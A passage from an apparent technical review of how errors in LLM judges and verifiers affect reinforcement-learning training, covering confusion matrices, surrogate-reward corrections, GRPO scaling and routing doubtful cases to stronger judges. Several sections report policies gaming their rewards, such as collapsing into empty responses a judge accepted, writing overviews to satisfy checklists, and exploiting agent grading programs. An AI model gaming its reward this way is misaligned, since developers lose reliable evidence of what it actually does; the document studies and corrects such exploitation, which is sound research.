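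A definition can also go out of date during training. Wei and colleagues tested a version of their scheme in which they sampled 256 answers to each question before training and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. For those questions, the model then received +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else, so if it later learned the correct answer, it would still receive −1 for giving it. With this addition to the three-way reward, the share of wrong answers on CRAG rose from 19.4% to 21.9%, and the score for correct answers minus wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues attribute the worse results to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

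When asked about Lizzo's Grammy awards, the model searched the web pages, found no statement that she had won the award, and concluded that the answer was 0. The answer was right, and the judge marked it correct. But the model had treated a lack of evidence as proof, which will sometimes lead to a wrong answer. If the designer wants the model to answer only when it has good grounds, "correct" is the wrong category to reward, because it also includes lucky guesses.

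Developers can find out which kind of problem they have by asking someone who knows the written definition, but not the judge's verdict, to label a sample of trajectories. If that person and the judge often disagree, the judge may be misapplying the category, or the wording may be too vague to settle the case. A second person's labels help to tell these apart. If both people and the judge agree on the labels but the designer dislikes the behaviour being rewarded, the definition needs to change. A more accurate judge would then reward the wrong behaviour more consistently.

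## Does a judge's measured accuracy predict the policy it trains?

Developers usually choose a judge by testing several on the same labelled trajectories and picking the most accurate. The few studies that have directly compared judges' accuracy with the policies they train suggest that accuracy only loosely predicts how good the policy will be. Some of the earlier results do support choosing by accuracy. With random errors, a higher J means faster improvement, and the larger and more accurate graders in Mu and colleagues' study trained policies that refused fewer harmless requests.

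### Two judges of the same programs

In one pair of runs in their coding experiments, Plesner and colleagues used a language model as a judge instead of running the unit tests. The judge read each program and its tests and predicted whether each test would pass. The researchers could also run the tests, so they knew when the judge was wrong. They trained Qwen3 8B once with each of two judges from the same model family, then scored the policies with real tests on new problems.

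| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Measured by the policy's best score, training with the larger judge produced 93% of the improvement that training with real tests did, and training with the smaller judge produced 53%. With the smaller judge, the policy peaked early and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. That looks like exploitation, though Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have shown how it happened.

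Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller judge had lower precision. Some of that low precision could be a result of the poor policy rather than a cause of it, because each judge graded only its own policy's outputs, and precision falls when fewer of those outputs are correct.

The judges may also have made different kinds of mistakes, and each was used in only one run. The surviving records don't show whether both runs treated programs without a marked code block the same way. Plesner and colleagues conclude that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, and propose no minimum accuracy for a judge.

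### Equal updates from unequal accuracy

Another of their experiments shows that two verifiers can differ greatly in accuracy and still give the policy the same updates on average. For each group of responses, the software made two independent random choices. With probability FN, it turned every passed test into a failure, and with probability FP, it turned every failed test into a pass. If only one of these happened, all the responses earned the same reward and the group had no effect. If both happened, every result was reversed. The advantages were therefore

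- unchanged with probability (1 − FN)(1 − FP)
- reversed with probability FN × FP
- zero otherwise

Swapping FN and FP leaves all three probabilities the same, but it can change the accuracy a lot. Suppose 80% of the test results are really passes. A verifier with FN = 5% and FP = 50% reports 86% of the results correctly, while one with the rates swapped reports 59% correctly. In single training runs at these settings, the best scores were 0.878 for the first verifier and 0.896 for the second. The less accurate verifier did no worse, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

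Real judges don't make mistakes in this way, and the equivalence is slightly inexact because the noise didn't affect a small format penalty. The experiment still shows that no general rule converts a judge's accuracy into the quality of the policy it trains.

The answer can also depend on how the developer measures the policy. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the results for 40% of whole groups, the share of problems the policy solved on the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%. The share it solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%.

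### A much better classifier

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained judges only to decide whether a response's final answer matches a reference answer. These judges are not general, but the study shows how misleading accuracy can be for comparing verifiers. The table covers mathematics questions from datasets that the judges had not trained on. The last column can be calculated from the other two, which together imply that about a fifth of the responses were correct.

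| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker from DeepSeek-Math | 79.8% | 11.7% | about 0.05 |
| Math-Verify, another rule-based checker | 87.7% | 64.2% | about 0.5 |
| xVerify, 7 billion parameters | 94.9% | 87.9% | 0.84 to 0.90 |

A program that rejected every response would have been about 80% accurate here, so the first verifier's accuracy is nearly meaningless. It accepted only about one in 15 correct answers. Accuracy also understates the difference between the other two verifiers. Their accuracies are 7 points apart, but J rises from about 0.5 for one to nearly 0.9 for the other.

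A later version of the paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B improved by 18.4% over its untrained performance when xVerify supplied the reward, and by less when Math-Verify did. The 18.4% includes the gain from training at all, so you would need the difference between the two trained policies to find out what effect the extra accuracy had.

That difference could well be smaller than one would expect from the values of J. By the same calculation, Math-Verify accepted only 2% to 5% of wrong answers but missed nearly half of the correct ones. Rules usually miss correct answers because of how the answers are written, and a policy can learn to write them differently, as in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The 19 models that produced Xverify's test responses had never trained against any of these verifiers, so they had no chance to adapt. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which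 compared verifiers both in training and on fixed answers, also found mixed results when models supplied the reward.

### Which errors hold a policy back?

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theory of why accuracy predicts so little. They study policy gradient, the family of training methods that includes GRPO, and ask which responses become more likely when some of the rewards are wrong. In the simplest version of their model, each response y has an internal score that sets its probability, and training changes it as follows:

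rate of change of y's score = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the current probability of response y, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A response's probability rises quickly only if the response is already common and its reward is above V.

Many errors are therefore harmless. If a bad response deserves −1 and gets −0.5, but the policy's average reward is 0, training still makes the response less likely. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces also has little effect, because π(y) is close to zero. The exception is an error that gives a low reward to the best response, since the policy then has no better response to learn.

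The guarantee for rare responses holds only if the misjudged responses start with a low enough combined probability, and that limit shrinks exponentially with training time. Even over a short run (one unit of time in the theory's equations, with a reward error of 1), the combined probability must start below one in a million to keep the policy within 1% of where correct rewards would have taken it. The theory is therefore compatible with the collapses that Egashira and colleagues saw from very low initial error rates.

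The most familiar harmful error is giving a bad response a higher reward than the best one, which the policy learns to exploit. Shang and colleagues add a second kind, in which a bad response gets a middling reward. If that response was more common than the best one at the start of training, the policy may keep producing it for a long time before moving to the best one.

For the same reason, some errors help. Suppose the best response deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, as in their simulations. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79% (invented for this example), its average reward is −0.62. The best response's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, and the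 best response is so rare, and its advantage so small, that its probability hardly rises.

If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response earns more than the average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

An abstention is the mediocre response in the question-answering scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose that on one question the policy is correct 10% of the time, abstains 40% of the time and is wrong 50% of the time. The average reward is −0.4, so abstaining gains at a rate of 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the correct answer at 0.10 × 1.4 = 0.14. If the judge labelled every abstention as wrong, abstaining would become less common and the correct answer would spread faster. That error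 would help on a question the policy can learn to answer, but the habit of guessing would probably carry over to questions it can't.

The theory treats one prompt at a time and assumes a very simple policy and an update calculated exactly instead of from samples, so we can't tell from it how much the carry-over matters. The answer also depends on how similar the responses are. If learning the mediocre response also makes the best one more likely, stopping at the mediocre one first may do no harm.

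### When partial credit backfires

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on real models using instructions with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two schemes. One gave half a point for each requirement the response met, and the other gave one point only if it met both.

When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two requirements were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work well. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the result doesn't depend only on how often the model initially met each requirement.

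A judge that labels every partial success correctly could train a worse policy than one that labels partial successes as failures. This matters for schemes with a middle category, such as the "partially satisfied" label that *Step 3.5 Flash* uses for research reports.

### Counting only the errors that might matter

Shang and colleagues used the theory to improve ranking accuracy, the usual measure of reward models. It is pairwise accuracy extended to test cases with several worse responses, all of which must score below the preferred one. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a case as right if

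highest score among the worse responses < max(score of the preferred response, policy's average score)

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.3 and the worse one 0.4. Ranking accuracy counts this as an error. If the policy's responses to that prompt average 0.5, harm-aware accuracy does not count it as an error, because the worse response scores below average and training should make it less common. If they average 0.35, both measures count it as an error. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

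To see which measure predicts training better, they trained each of four small language models three times with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model, not used in training, supplied the "true" rewards. For each language model, they ranked the 13 reward models by accuracy and by how much the true reward rose during training, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had the higher correlation, and choosing the reward model that scored best on it usually lost less of the achievable improvement. The results were similar on a second set of prompts and with a different source of true rewards. Weighting the test cases by how likely the policy was to write the responses did not consistently help.

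The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 before chance is unlikely to explain it, so for any one language model, ranking the reward models by accuracy was hardly better than ranking them at random. The conditions were also unusually favourable, with two advantages that a developer relying on a public benchmark lacks. The same model supplied the true rewards for measuring accuracy and for evaluating the policy, and the main results used the training prompts for both.

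Category rewards might be more predictable than these results suggest, because two judges that assign the same labels always produce the same rewards. Reward models, by contrast, can agree on which response is better and still differ in how far apart they score the two, and the size of that gap affects training.

Harm-aware accuracy itself doesn't work well with labels, though. Suppose a judge gives 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to the rest, and each test case pairs a good response with a bad one. If the judge accepts the bad response, the case counts as an error because no score exceeds 1. If it rejects the bad response, the case counts as right whenever the policy earns any reward on that prompt, even if the judge also rejected the good response. The measure then ignores false negatives. A judge that accepts 10% of good responses and no bad ones could score 100%, although its J is only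 0.1.

### Accuracy changes with the policy

Even a suitable measure describes the judge's performance on the responses in the test set, and training changes what the policy writes. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger, according to Gupta and Joshi. The study covered answers from 15 models, and the trend also appeared with two other prompts and in a test with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

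A drop of that size may not show up in the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers throughout, the weaker writer is right 30% of the time, and the stronger one is right 90% of the time. These three figures are invented. The last row of the table shows what could happen if the weaker writer instead trained against the judge.

| Who writes the answers | Truly correct | Judge's accuracy | Judge's precision | J |
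|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30% | 75% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Stronger model | 90% | 83% | 91% | 0.07 |
| Weaker model after training | 54% | 55% | 55% | 0.04 |

With the stronger writer, the judge's accuracy and precision both rise because the writer gives fewer wrong answers for the judge to miss. But the judge can barely tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the policy would learn almost nothing more from its verdicts. A developer who monitored only accuracy would think the judge had improved.

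Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, none of which had trained on the judge's verdicts, so their results don't show how quickly a judge's accuracy falls during a training run. A policy might improve less during training than the gap between their weakest and strongest models. But training selects for mistakes the judge accepts, which can lower the judge's detection rate even if the policy's wrong answers become no more sophisticated.

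The last row illustrates this selection. It uses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 0.25, and assumes that the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict. Training then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by about 55 relative to the rejected ones. Before training, the judge rejects 68% of the policy's wrong answers. Afterwards it rejects about 4%, because nearly all the wrong answers that remain are ones it accepts. Its accuracy falls from 75% to 55%, even though its verdict on each answer stays the same.

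The policy may also start to write things that a test set of ordinary responses doesn't contain. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the researchers turned each instruction into a list of requirements and rewarded the policy for meeting them. They kept each requirement narrow, objective and easy to check, partly because they expected false positives to do more harm than false negatives. Even so, in early experiments the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself, which the researchers took as a sign of reward hacking. An overview can touch on every item in a checklist, so a judge might be able to defend each verdict and still reward a useless text.

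A measurement taken before training stays valid for longer when the policy changes little. Zhang's check of programs from an untrained model predicted fairly well which tasks would later produce false positives, but that policy improved very little. The policy that Plesner and colleagues trained with the smaller judge gained more than 20 points before it began to decline. By then the judge was rewarding programs quite unlike the policy's first ones, which are all that a test before training would have covered.

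## How can the errors be measured, corrected or reduced?

Training changes what the policy writes, so a developer has to measure the judge's error rates on labelled samples of the policy's current outputs. The labels give an estimate of the confusion matrix, which the developer can use to adjust the rewards so that each true category receives the intended amount on average. This adjustment is reliable only when the errors are close to random. Other methods try to prevent errors, for example by sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge.

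### Estimating the confusion matrix

The developer draws trajectories at random, and people assign each one a true category without seeing the judge's label. The judge's labels for the trajectories in each true category then form one row of the matrix. Checking only the trajectories that the judge flagged takes less work, but it measures precision and can't show what misconduct the judge missed.

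Error rates estimated from small samples are imprecise. Suppose the judge flags as cheating 4 of 200 runs that people have identified as honest. The estimated false-flag rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. If the agent cheats in 1 run in 100 and the judge catches 95% of cheating, the share of flags that are correct could be from 16% to 64%. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point on either side would take about 3,000 honest runs.

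The row for a rare category is harder to estimate. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, the judge flags 95 of the 100 cheating runs and 1,998 honest ones. If people check all 2,093 flagged runs and a random 2,000 of the others, they will find the 95 but probably none of the 5 the judge missed. Finding none in 2,000 is compatible with up to about 147 missed cases among all the unflagged runs, so the judge's detection rate could still be as low as 39% after more than 4,000 labels.

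A developer can avoid this problem by producing bad trajectories on purpose, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones the policy produces. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing the judge on the policy's own output at the start and end of training, and reporting either both error rates or J with a margin of error. More frequent checks may be necessary. In one set of experiments they describe, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two.

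### Testing a failure rate with an imperfect judge

After training, a developer may want to show that the policy fails less often than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a few human labels with many verdicts from a judge. If the judge flags a share d of the failures and a share f of the good responses, then

share flagged = f + (d − f) × true failure rate

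Developers can use estimates of the judge's error rates to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of responses flagged. Suppose the limit is 25%, and people have labelled 100 responses, 20 of them failures. The judge flagged 19 of the failures and 4 of the 80 good responses, so it catches about 95% of failures and wrongly flags about 5% of good responses. If the true failure rate is 25%, the judge should flag about 27.5% of responses (0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 75%).

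The judge now labels 10,000 more responses. The developer can't certify the policy just because the judge flags fewer than 27.5% of them, because d and f come from only 100 responses and could be wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore lower the cut-off:

cut-off = a′ − 1.645 × √( a′(1 − a′)/n + a²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/m₀ )

Here a is the limit (25%), a′ the matching flagged share (27.5%), n the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of failures and good responses in the human sample. With the factor 1.645, the chance of certifying a policy that is over the limit is about 5%. The cut-off is a flagged share of 23.8%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 20.9%.

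An ordinary test on the 100 human labels alone would require an observed failure rate below 17.9%, so the judge helps. If the developer knew d and f exactly, a rate below 24.2% would be enough. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels, so more verdicts from the judge would barely help. A weaker judge, with d at 90% and f at 10%, would give a threshold of 18.7%, hardly better than the human labels alone.

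In tests on toxic comments and chatbot responses, the method kept the rate of wrongful certification near 5%, and with a good judge it certified acceptable models more often than a test using only human labels did. Prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to adjust the judge's average without estimating d and f, usually did even better. Feng and colleagues prefer explicit error rates because these rates help a developer choose a judge.

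The method handles only pass-or-fail results, and its approximations become unreliable when failures are rare. In the cheating example, the judge flags 2.1% of all runs. If the developer knows only that the false-flag rate is between 0.5% and 5%, the true cheating rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.6%.

### Choosing rewards that come out right on average

With random errors, the policy learns from the effective rewards Cr, where C is the confusion matrix and r is the list of rewards for the labels. Wang, Liu and Li replace r with surrogate rewards r̂, chosen so that the judge's errors turn them back into the intended ones:

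Cr̂ = r, so r̂ = C⁻¹r

For Judge A, the fairly good hypothetical judge from the earlier section on expected rewards, the surrogate rewards are about +1.24 for a label of "correct", +0.07 for "abstaining" and −1.49 for "wrong". Keeping one more decimal place, the three true categories then earn on average

- correct: 0.90 × 1.242 + 0.02 × 0.066 − 0.08 × 1.487 = 1.00
- abstaining: 0.01 × 1.242 + 0.94 × 0.066 − 0.05 × 1.487 = 0.00
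- wrong: 0.15 × 1.242 + 0.05 × 0.066 − 0.80 × 1.487 = −1.00

Correcting for Judge A's errors raises the confidence threshold for answering from 41.5% back to 50%. The same method works for Judge B, whose errors rewarded wrong answers more than abstentions, but it makes the rewards much noisier.

| Judge | Judged correct | Judged abstaining | Judged wrong | Standard deviation of an abstention's reward |
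|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A | +1.24 | +0.07 | −1.49 | 0.36 |
| B | +1.31 | +1.08 | −2.52 | 1.65 |

Judge B labels 30% of abstentions as wrong, and each of those now loses 2.52 points. The abstentions it recognises have to receive 1.08 points each to bring the average over all abstentions back to 0. The policy would need about 21 times as many abstentions as with Judge A to average out the noise to the same degree.

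With two categories, inverting the matrix gives an accepted trajectory a reward of (1 − FP)/J and a rejected one a reward of −FP/J. The gap between them is 1/J, which is about 1.4 at J = 0.7 and 5 at J = 0.2. The variance due to the judge's errors grows with 1/J². At J = 0 the matrix has no inverse, because the judge's labels carry no information about the true category.

An outdated matrix can leave most of the problem uncorrected. Suppose the developer measured Judge A before training, and its error rates then drifted to those of Judge B. With the surrogate rewards for Judge A, the threshold for answering would be about 4.5%, so the policy would still guess on nearly every question.

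The number of error rates to estimate also grows quickly, from 6 with three categories to 90 with a ten-point score. Chen and colleagues extend the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into equal intervals. Wang, Liu and Li point out that narrower intervals lose less detail but require a larger matrix.

### Corrections for a right-or-wrong reward

Cai and colleagues developed two corrections for training language models on accepted and rejected answers. The backward correction uses the two-category surrogate rewards just described and needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FN). It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by FN and the update for a rejected answer by FN − 1.

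Suppose FN is 20% and FP is 10%. A good response then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a bad one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70, which is −J. On average, then, the update only lowers the probability of bad responses, and that probability shifts to good ones.

GRPO normally subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. With two labels, this would cancel both corrections, because any two rewards give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values without dividing by the standard deviation. With three categories, the usual normalization doesn't cancel the correction completely, because the correction also moves the middle reward relative to the other two. In a group of two responses, it still cancels the correction as long as the three rewards keep their order.

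One way to estimate the false negative rate during training is to send a random 10% of the answers that a rule rejects to TinyV, a small language model. Suppose the rule accepts 500 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV rechecks 50 of the other 500 and judges 14 of them correct. That suggests the rule wrongly rejected about 140 answers in all, so the false negative rate is about 140 / (500 + 140), or 22%. A running average smooths the estimate across training steps.

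The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule with rechecks | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
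| Rule with rechecks and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The full method improved on the rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It needed few calls to TinyV, about 8,000 in one run, or 9% of the sampled answers. Rechecking without the correction did worse than the rule alone for three of the four models, which suggests that some of the overturned answers were wrong.

The small language models used as verifiers are a likely weak point. An earlier table gives a language-model verifier's error rates on MATH-500 as 33.6% and 16.2%. Cai and colleagues report that the verifier wrongly accepted 168 of 500 responses and wrongly rejected 81. Both percentages are therefore shares of all 500 responses, so they understate the false positive and false negative rates, and the table's J of 0.50 is too high. With these counts, J can't exceed about 0.04, however many of the responses were correct.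 The rule's false negative rate was also higher than the table's 10.4%.

With artificial errors (10% false positives and 20% false negatives), both corrections brought the policies close to those trained on clean rewards. They also prevented losses in performance on other tasks. Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% with uncorrected noise but stayed at about 74% with either correction.

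It isn't clear why the corrections helped so much. With two categories, neither random errors nor the corrections change the expected direction of the update. They change its size relative to the KL penalty, but that penalty was very small in these experiments. The corrected runs also left out the division by the group's standard deviation, so some of the benefit may come from that. A run with noisy rewards and no division would separate the two effects.

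### Correcting GRPO's scale

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the same surrogate rewards in two ways. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J. For ordinary GRPO, they estimate the variance the rewards would have had with a perfect verifier and divide by its square root. In small groups this estimate can be negative, for example when one of eight responses earns the reward and the error rates are FP = 20% and FN = 30%, so the software needs a lower limit on it.

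They tested the method with reward models, converting each score into a verdict of correct or wrong. To measure the error rates, they set aside 20% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers, which left 747 correct and 747 corrupted answers. For one reward model, J was 0.46, and their general formula guarantees an error of at most 0.11 with 95% confidence. An ordinary interval based on the measured rates would be less than half as wide, at about 0.045 on either side.

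The results with Dr. GRPO were:

| Policy | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On code, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs and J was only 0.24, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

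Chance could explain some of these differences. In another experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues used the surrogate rewards with GRPO's usual division, which should change nothing according to their algebra. Yet that run scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for the uncorrected run. If two runs with equivalent rewards can differ by 3.7 points, the two-point gains for Qwen are weak evidence. The gains of 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama are more convincing.

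With artificial errors, the correction helped in every Dr. GRPO test. Llama sometimes scored about 5 points higher with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones. Recovered information can't explain this, because the clean rewards already contain all of it. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Dividing the advantages by J also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, so a developer might get a similar gain by reducing the penalty directly.

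### Why average rates can't correct a pattern

A correction based on average error rates gives every trajectory with the same label the same new reward, whether the trajectory was labelled correctly or exploited a weakness in the judge. In the earlier example, Judge A accepts 55% of long, confident wrong answers and 5% of other wrong answers, or 15% overall. With the surrogate rewards for Judge A, a long, confident wrong answer receives an average of 0.55 × 1.24 + 0.05 × 0.07 − 0.40 × 1.49, or about +0.09, and other wrong answers receive about −1.27. The average over all wrong answers is −1, as intended, but a long, confident one still receives more than an abstention.

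If the verifier always accepts one wrong answer and rejects the right one, a two-category correction can't give the right answer the higher reward, because it only rescales the rewards and adds a constant. This explains why the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, in experiments by Zhu and Kang that Gupta and Joshi report. The wrong labels in those experiments were the model's own mistakes.

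Some error patterns do less harm. Cai and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. But J was positive in every format, and the errors within a format were close to random, so the policy could not reliably earn rewards for wrong answers.

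A developer could estimate a separate matrix for each type of prompt or response, but would need to know which types matter and have a labelled sample for each. Neither group tested its corrections against an error that the policy could learn to exploit.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cheap judge can classify the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a more accurate judge. Suppose the cheap judge has low confidence on 20% of cases and is wrong on 40% of those, but is wrong on only 5% of the others, for an overall error rate of 12%. Suppose also that the stronger judge is wrong on 10% of the cases in each group. Sending it the low-confidence 20% reduces the overall error rate to 6%, while sending it a random 20% reduces the rate only to 11.6%.

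In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested sending a reward model's uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge. The reward model compares two responses and estimates its uncertainty from how far the pair lies from its training data. A close call between two responses similar to the training data doesn't count as uncertain, because a stronger judge might not settle it either. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a reasoning model decides which response is better or declares a tie. Each response's advantage is its average reward difference from the others in the group.

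On two public benchmarks, the reward model was less accurate on the pairs it was less certain about. Xu and colleagues got better accuracy and better policies when they routed pairs to the strong judge based on uncertainty than when they routed them at random, with the same number of calls to the judge. A better judge could help a lot on difficult pairs. One leading reward model was right on 46.6% of the hard cases in RM-Bench, below chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right on 78.9%.

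Using the strong judge takes time, because it writes out its reasoning for each pair it receives, and a group of eight responses contains 28 pairs. The errors in this test came from unfamiliar text. Mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence never reach the strong judge, so a policy could still exploit them. A general judge has no specialised training set to compare new text with, so the developer would need another sign of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated verdicts.

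Other projects use a language model to check answers that a rule has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy in its developers' own experiments and made each training step 6% slower, though nobody reported its false positive rate. A different combination of rule and model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Replacing the verifier altogether may improve accuracy less. xVerify is a far better classifier than Math-Verify, but the policy trained with it was only 0.8 points better. All three projects mainly tested whether they could recover correct answers that a rule had missed.

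### Narrower questions and missing labels

A developer can also replace one broad category with several yes-or-no questions, as Mu and colleagues did for refusals. The answers show which part of a definition causes trouble, and people can check each part separately. Gupta and Joshi point to a checklist-based judge that scored below specialised reward models on a benchmark but trained better policies. This evidence comes from general instruction-following, where the errors were mistaken judgements of quality. Using several questions requires more judging for each response, and someone has to write the questions.

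The rule for combining the answers can create new errors. If a response must pass five checks and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time, a response that should pass will do so only 77% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. If any one of five signs counts as cheating and the judge wrongly reports each sign in 1% of honest runs, it will wrongly flag about 5% of honest runs. Combining the answers with fitted weights, or requiring more than one sign, would limit the effect of a single mistake.

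The judge could also decline to label doubtful trajectories. If it is wrong 12% of the time and declines the 10% of cases that contain half of its mistakes, its error rate on the rest falls to 6.7%. None of the training experiments described so far gave a judge this option. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, in experiments that trained policies on the majority answer among their own samples. Gupta and Joshi report that using an unreliable checker to give some votes more weight improved training, but using it to discard answers made training worse.

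The developer has to decide how to handle a trajectory without a label. If its reward is 0, the question-answering model gets the same reward for an unclassifiable answer as for saying it doesn't know, and may learn to write answers that the judge can't classify. If the software removes the trajectory from the group, the model avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. Sending some of these trajectories to a person would reduce the incentive, but each one needs another human label.

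### Retraining the judge

Retraining the judge on new labels can correct a weakness that the policy has exploited. Li and colleagues, whose search for trigger words was described earlier, also trained policies against a judge with such weaknesses. In 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, the policy collapsed, mostly into writing empty responses that the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining the judge on known triggers reduced average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets.

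This is the most direct evidence that a correction can stop exploitation during training, but it comes from one policy paired with one judge. When Li and colleagues repeated their search on the retrained judges, they found new triggers that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time. A policy that trains for long enough might find them too, so the judges may need more than one round of retraining.

Repeating the process during the run would require new human labels each time. Labelling 200 trajectories every 50 steps would take 2,000 labels over 500 steps, compared with 12,800 to replace a flawed verifier with human readers on every tenth step. A sample of 200 would contain about ten examples of a trick that had spread to 5% of the policy's outputs, but would probably miss a trick that had only just appeared. Changing the judge also changes the reward partway through training, so the developer has to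 measure the confusion matrix again.

Removing the opportunity for an error can take less work than teaching the judge to detect it. In Zhang's study of leaky programming tests, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the false positives they caused. Gupta and Joshi describe a project that made the grading programs for agents harder to manipulate. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. However, the project tested finished models and did not train new ones.
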